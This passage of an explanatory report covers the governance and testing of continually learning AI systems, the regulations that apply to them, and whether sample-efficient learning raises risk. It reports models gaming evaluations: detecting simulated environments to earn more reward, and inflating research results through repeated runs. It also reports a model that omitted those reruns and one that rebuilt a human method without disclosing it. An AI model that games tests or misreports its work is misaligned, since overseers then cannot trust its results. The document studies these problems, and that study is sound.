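The Oxford group compares this to a half-life, though nobody has measured one for a commercial system. The half-life would probably vary a lot from model to model, since in earlier experiments a single round of fine-tuning badly weakened refusals in some models and hardly affected them in others.

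Chan makes the same point about two standard methods. A model card, the report that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks, describes tests of a fixed version. Training a model to follow human preferences is a large and expensive part of its development, so developers can't repeat it after every update. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

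Persistent memory already causes a milder form of the problem, because two people who use the same frozen model may get different behaviour. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) therefore recommends testing whole histories of use. Evaluators would vary the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings to see, for example, whether an assistant that has guessed at a user's weakness brings it up in unrelated conversations. Tests with simulated users can reveal such patterns, but simulated distress is not evidence of how real people would feel.

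### The cost of testing again

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails. The tests also have to resemble the requests the system will get, which is hard to arrange when some come from attackers.

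These numbers apply to one snapshot, so a company that updates its system 250 times a year would need 7.5 million tests. At one cent each, the tests would cost $75,000, which a large company could easily afford. If each test were a long task that cost $10 to run and grade, the total would be $75 million. In Chan's example, even one-cent tests would cost $216 million a day.

More testing also produces more false alarms. Suppose none of the 250 updates does any harm, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem. The company should then expect about 12 false alarms a year, and somebody has to investigate each one.

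A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real problems easier to miss. Suppose a model normally complies with 5% of harmful requests, and the developer tries 1,000 such requests on each new version. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test has about an 86% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or one false alarm every four years, the chance of detecting that rise falls to about 44%. A lasting rise would probably still be detected within a few updates, since the chance of missing it five times in a row is about 6%.

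Testing less often saves money but can miss short-lived faults. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) identified a "stability gap", in which a network's performance on old tasks drops when it starts learning a new one and then recovers. Tests run only at the end of each task miss the drop, but anyone using the network in the meantime would notice it.

A system can also learn from repeated tests. Chan and the Oxford group warn that a model might learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Developers can reduce this danger by switching learning off during a test and using new questions each time. Even then, some models may behave differently in tests. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect whether it is in a simulated environment, and tries tricks there to earn a higher reward.

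### What developers could do instead

Researchers have proposed several ways to manage a changing system without repeating every test. The Oxford group suggested some of them in January 2026 but considered none of its suggestions fully developed.

| Procedure | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Limits on drift that trigger new tests | Proposal, though training can reduce drift in small models |
| Logs of what the system learned | Readable notes provide a partial log, but logs of weight changes are a proposal |
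| Release by snapshot | In use at Cursor |
| Rollback to an earlier version | OpenAI did this with GPT-4o |
| A fixed part and a learning part | Common where notes change and weights don't |
| Cheap continuous monitors | In use on frozen models, with some experiments on learning systems |
| Checks on internal safety mechanisms | Proposal |

*Limits on drift* would let a developer keep relying on old test results while the system stays close to the tested version. If the new version gives a different answer on at most a fraction d of requests, its failure rate can be at most d higher than before. If the original tests ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, for example, a system with a drift limit of 1% could still fail on about 1 in 100 requests.

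An average can also hide the changes that matter most. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model could switch from refusing all harmful requests to granting them all while changing only 0.1% of its answers. A useful limit on drift would therefore have to apply to harmful requests separately. *Layered Mutability* (2026) recommends recording the system's baseline behaviour and raising an alarm when the total departure from it grows too large, because a review of individual changes can miss their combined effect.

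*Logs* would help investigators work out what caused an incident. If CodeBot started helping with malware, a log might show that it had just learned from thousands of conversations in which users objected to refusals. But a log of training examples doesn't show what the network learned from them, and it may contain private conversations.

*Release by snapshot* means that the system learns in the background while users get a fixed version. Each new version has to pass tests before it replaces the old one, so people again use the version that the developer tested. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor releases Composer this way. Release by snapshot is the most practical of these procedures, but it depends on the tests, and Cursor's tests did not stop Composer from learning to avoid risky edits.

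*Rollback* to an earlier version limits how long a bad one stays in use, if the developer has kept a sound version and knows which one it is. If a fault developed gradually over months, rollback might also discard a lot of useful learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that pause or undo learning when a monitor detects trouble. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, so that its behaviour stays predictable.

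*Separating a fixed part from a learning part* is difficult within one network because the same weights support both refusals and other abilities. Chan asks whether methods such as elastic weight consolidation could protect a core of values while the rest of the network changes. It is easier to keep the whole network fixed and store lessons as notes, but notes alone can weaken refusals, as they did in Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

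*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) tested a combination of these ideas on image recognition. New weights had to meet safety and performance standards. While the system was running, monitors checked whether incoming images resembled those each network had trained on, and a manager program used the monitors' trust scores to decide the final answer. The demonstration is useful, but an image classifier is much easier to check than an assistant that can do almost any office task.

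Monitors that need little computation could run all the time. Chan points to small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect problems about as well as a separate language model does, with a fraction of the computation. *Metamorphic testing* checks whether answers are consistent, so it works even when the right answer changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, before and after the laws change. Chan notes that nobody had applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a monitor designed for the original model may miss new kinds of failure as the model changes, or raise alarms about things the model has since learned to do properly.

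*Checks on internal mechanisms* would involve finding the parts of a network that produce a refusal. The Oxford group suggests that if researchers knew that 50 internal features were responsible, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might find damage before it affected the model's answers. However, current methods for studying networks assume fixed weights, and researchers lack mature methods for following a mechanism as the network changes.

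### Forecasting where a system will go

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every update of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose finding out before release how the system tends to develop. Copies of the system would learn from many sessions with simulated users, some of them hostile. At regular intervals, evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy. Developers could then use the results to train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy will change, so that they can intervene early.

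Such forecasts may fail for the same reason long-range weather forecasts do. If tiny differences in experience grow quickly, two nearly identical assistants may come to behave very differently. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated users might never lead it into the dangerous ones. Simulations can therefore reveal a danger, but they can't rule one out, however many turn out well. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how serious these obstacles are for real systems, and recommend starting with today's assistants, which already learn through notes and long conversations.

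### European rules for systems that learn

The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems to include those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that they can change while in use. The Act's strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before a company puts a high-risk system on the market, the system must go through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets these requirements.

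A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the company did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the company determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must also have covered the change.

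Article 15 also requires companies to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. For example, a hiring system that rejects most applicants from one town will get little evidence that it was wrong about them.

A company therefore has to predict how its system will change. If it defines the permitted changes broadly, it can make more updates without a new assessment, but it has to assess more at the start. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the company does the assessment itself rather than an outside body. For these uses, the strictness of the exception depends on the company's own predictions and checks, unless a regulator intervenes.

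*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives examples of cases where these rules can be hard to apply. In one, an employer retrains a hiring system on the past year's applications, which seems routine but could change how well the system works for different groups of people. In another, a hospital uses four AI systems in sequence. The first system's supplier updates it to estimate surgical risk better, within the limits of an approved plan. A second system uses those estimates to decide when to warn nurses about a patient, and its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed that system. The combination could therefore become less safe even if each system complies with the rules.

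*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It did not amend Article 15 or the exception for systems that learn.

Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether gradual learning counts as a change of design. If it doesn't, a hiring system released in November 2027 could keep learning without ever needing an assessment, unless a public authority uses it. In that case, it has to comply by August 2030.

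A coding assistant such as CodeBot would not normally be high-risk. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment and so have no agreed baseline for judging later changes. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

### Medical devices and aircraft

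The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

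For example, a plan might let a company use images from a new type of scanner to retrain a program that finds tumours, provided that the program still finds at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. A plan can include automatic updates, but the device must keep its intended use. The main advantage over self-assessment is that a regulator reviews the limits before the device starts to change.

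This works well for a device with one job, because the manufacturer can list the likely changes and measure their effects. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, because users may teach it things the developer never considered. A plan could still limit how the assistant learns, for instance by allowing it to save new notes but not change its weights, or by requiring certain tests before each release.

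The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more cautious. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that are frozen when approved, not those that keep learning in service. A manufacturer can still train an improved model on the ground and seek approval for it. The European Union's July regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, but this doesn't by itself allow an aircraft's safety systems to learn in flight.

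### Do frontier-model laws cover gradual change?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some gradual changes. A developer of a *frontier model*, one of the most powerful general-purpose models, must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must also publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each company largely sets its own threshold.

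A series of small updates could therefore escape the reporting requirement even if their combined effect was large. A company could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it reported on.

Other duties under SB 53 don't depend on a new release. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whether the cause was the original training or something the model learned later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. These duties would apply to a system that keeps learning, but an incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong.

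Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if each user's copy learns separately, there may be as many models as users, and an audit of the original will reveal little about any of them. Training compute, which some laws use to decide which models to cover, also becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise predicts that continual learning will weaken rules that focus on the model, and suggests monitoring after release as a possible remedy. Wilf-Townsend points out that monitoring every user's copy could seriously invade users' privacy. Regulators could instead control how developers allow their models to change, which is close to what the FDA does with its plans.

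It may also be unclear who is responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a laboratory trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent probably can't test for this change, and the laboratory, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. A log of updates could help a court trace the change to the agent's use of the system, but the court would still have to decide whether the laboratory or the software company should have prevented it.

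## Would human-level sample efficiency make advanced AI more dangerous?

A test before release measures what a system can do at the time. If the system needed no more practice than a person does, it could learn within weeks a skill it lacked when tested. Some researchers therefore expect efficient learning to make advanced AI much more dangerous. Others expect it to make AI easier to correct, or think AI can become dangerous without it.

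### Skills that nobody trained

Models need many examples to learn a skill, which gives some protection against rare kinds of harm. Companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model one office skill, but hardly anyone would write thousands of worked examples of sabotaging a water plant, and an attacker would struggle to collect them. A model that learned as efficiently as a person might need only the plant's manuals and a few attempts.

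Sample efficiency matters most when each attempt is slow. If trying a laboratory technique takes a week, a learner that needs 200 attempts to master it will take almost four years, while one that needs five will take five weeks. The time saved is the same whether the technique is used to make a medicine or a poison.

The best models have started to learn this way. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports results from EBR-bench, in which a model plays a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice, and they improved almost as much as people do.

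### Pooling what many copies learn

Copies of a model might be able to merge what they learn, which people can't do. Dwarkesh Patel raised this possibility on his podcast in November 2025 with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Patel argued that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy at the same time and combined their knowledge, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even if nobody improved the learning algorithm. A thousand copies would gain a thousand years of experience in one year, compared with about forty years in a human career.

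Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but hard to predict because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds. Another obstacle is technical: lessons from a thousand different jobs could interfere with one another in a single set of weights, although copies can already share notes and Cursor's Composer learns from all its users at once.

Pooling experience would favour the company with the most copies at work, since more users bring more experience, which attracts more users. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) lists continual learning among the forces concentrating the AI industry, along with scarce computing power and economies of scale in training.

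### Could one graphics card be enough?

The opposite worry is that efficient learning would let almost anyone build a powerful system. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI, based mainly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming computer of the time could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on making the program efficient. He treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what the AI would need. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses carries about one signal a second, and each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the total is about 10^14 operations a second. That is close to the 8.3 × 10^13 of an RTX 4090, a top gaming card in 2023. The brain also learns on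 the same hardware it thinks with, so an AI that worked the same way could be trained on any card that could run it.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Signals in the brain are sparse, and graphics cards handle sparse signals poorly. Memory is also a problem, because the card's 24 gigabytes hold about 48 billion numbers at four bits each, or one for every 2,000 synapses. Byrnes's estimate therefore requires a program that does the brain's work with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has synapses.

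If he is right, laws that rely on training compute would miss such a system. One card running for eighteen years performs about 4.7 × 10^22 operations, and using more cards to finish sooner wouldn't change the total. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 2,000 times as many. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 200 times as many, pose systemic risk. A threshold low enough to catch the system would also cover GPT-3, from 2020, and many harmless models. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, but only if it knows the model exists.

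The LessWrong essay that Byrnes disputed reaches the opposite conclusion about computing power. It argues that training a human-level AI would probably take more than a thousand times the computing power of a consumer graphics card. Most known methods for learning from less data do more computation on each example, as q0 did. A system that learned from few real events would probably have to replay them, imagine others and plan. Programs that learn this way are efficient in small, closed environments such as games, but the real world is much larger.

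A thousand times Byrnes's figure would be about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The essay also accepts that a finished model might run on a consumer card even if training it required a data centre. Rules on training would then apply to the developer but not to someone who had copied the weights, although a copy running on such a card might lack the computing power to learn much more.

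The essay has better evidence about today's methods. But Byrnes's claim is about an algorithm that nobody has found, so the resources that current methods need can't refute it. The brain shows that a learner can be efficient with both data and energy, but that efficiency may not carry over to graphics cards.

### Easier to correct?

Better learning could also prevent accidents. A Go program that learned why a ring of stones was in danger would not lose to the same trick again, and a system that learned from one correction would repeat fewer mistakes.

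Sutskever wonders whether unreliable generalisation also explains why an AI's understanding and pursuit of what people want are both fragile. If so, a system that generalised as well as people do might be easier to align, or make act as people intend. He adds that nobody can yet say what much better generalisation would do.

Byrnes is less hopeful, because he expects efficient learners to acquire their goals differently from language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which also gives them a fairly good sense of what an instruction means. A brain-like AI would instead learn by pursuing rewards that its programmers chose. If they chose badly, it would be indifferent to human welfare, and nobody knows what they should choose. It would also keep changing as it ran, and a company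 that often paused it for inspection could lose to a less careful rival.

Sutskever's hope and Byrnes's worry are compatible. Better generalisation helps if the system learns from good examples of what people want, but does harm if it learns from a badly chosen reward. The risk therefore depends on whether developers make language models more efficient or replace them with something else.

Another advantage of efficient learning is that people could read all the training data. A person takes in roughly 200 million words by the age of eighteen. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through that many in about seven years, and a small team could do it in one. The same reader would need about 700,000 years to read twenty trillion tokens. However, the check would need to be thorough, because each document would have more influence on an efficient learner.

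### Dangerous without being efficient

An AI system can be powerful even if it learns inefficiently because, as Patel pointed out, a company can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of sessions. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles a billion sessions, training adds $1 to the cost of each session.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos. A model can practise mathematics millions of times because a computer can check the answers. Attempts to break into computers also plainly succeed or fail, so a model's need for many examples is little protection against hacking. Efficient learning would add more danger in tasks that are rare, slow or hard to check.

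### A fast learner instead of a finished expert

Sutskever thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has misled people. It suggests a system that can do every job on the day of its release, but by that standard a human isn't an AGI either, because people lack most knowledge and learn what they need. He would instead produce something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little. Copies would then learn to work as programmers or doctors, and their release would include a period of trial and error.

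He concludes that any plan must include gradual release. Safe Superintelligence had intended to go straight to superintelligence without selling products along the way, and he still saw merit in that because it spares a company the pressures of competition. But he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI early and in steps, because people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it. Once they do, he expects companies to become much more cautious about safety, and governments and the public to want to act. Another reason, which Patel gave in the interview, is that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, found faults and fixed them.

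Both arguments assume that people can react before the system has changed too much. That is doubtful if copies learn quickly and pool their lessons, because a system released to a few hospitals could be much more capable a month later without any new release. Gradual release of a fast learner would therefore have to limit what it may learn as well as how many people can use it. Medical students are already limited in this way, and may perform a procedure alone only after supervisors have watched them do it. Sutskever also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, but he didn't know how to do it.

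### Could AI research find the missing method?

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Those researchers would still be inefficient learners themselves.

The research group Epoch AI tested a small part of this plan in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access to invent a better way to train a language model after pre-training. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes.

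Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or a generous 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points too high. Both models' notes mention this effect, but Fable 5's write-up mentions the reruns only in passing, and Sol's leaves them out. People would therefore have to check research done by an AI carefully, especially if it produced a new learning method for use in later systems.

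The newer models' training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was one task, and the comparison favors the humans because the researchers picked the human method after it had succeeded. Nobody has measured how many human researchers would match it with the same 3,000 hours. The result is good evidence that mid-2026 models could not reliably make such discoveries alone, but it doesn't show how much they help people make them. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Fable 5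 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to make as much progress as the others made in eight.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects much more than this. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

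Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. AI is best at well-defined problems, which it solves by persistence and by connecting ideas from different areas. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, so this leaves out much of what matters in mathematics. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can test by experiment. Patel also cites a friend's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

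Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that finding a measure that a system can't game is most of the work. Patel answered with several measures, including a model's error on text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game measure supports Wu more than Patel, because the best models already need fewer actions than people in the small games of ARC-AGI-3 but still can't learn Patel's video editing on the job.

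Sample efficiency looks suited to automated research, because anyone can fix the amount of training text and measure the error. But a method that works on a small amount of text may stop working on more, as happened with training on cellular automata. Automated researchers might also improve AI without making it a more efficient learner. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did.

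### Facts and values

Most of these disagreements are factual. Experiments could show whether a network can combine lessons from many jobs without losing some of them, and whether systems that generalise better also learn values better. The dispute over graphics cards will be harder to settle, because only a working system could prove Byrnes right, and by then it would be too late to design rules for such a system.

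People who disagree about how likely an AI risk is may still agree on whether to prepare for it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If preparing costs C and would avert a loss of H, it is worthwhile whenever the probability is above C/H. The two estimates therefore lead to different decisions only if C/H falls between them. Both men agreed that the world needs a plan.

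The sizes of C and H depend partly on what people value. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He wants to pause improvements to the algorithms of the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. Such a pause would cover efficient learning methods that a limit on computing power would miss, though inspectors can track chips more easily than algorithms. Someone who accepts Christiano's odds could still oppose the pause if they gave enough weight to patients whom faster medical research might save.

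People also disagree about who should hold power. Someone who mainly fears terrorists may want a few companies to control efficient learners, while someone who mainly fears those companies may want everyone to have one. Sutskever would like the first very powerful systems to care about all sentient life, which he thinks would include the AIs themselves. Patel objected that AIs would eventually far outnumber people, so a system with this goal might not leave people in control. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best goal. Experiments can't settle how much the interests of such AIs should count against human control.
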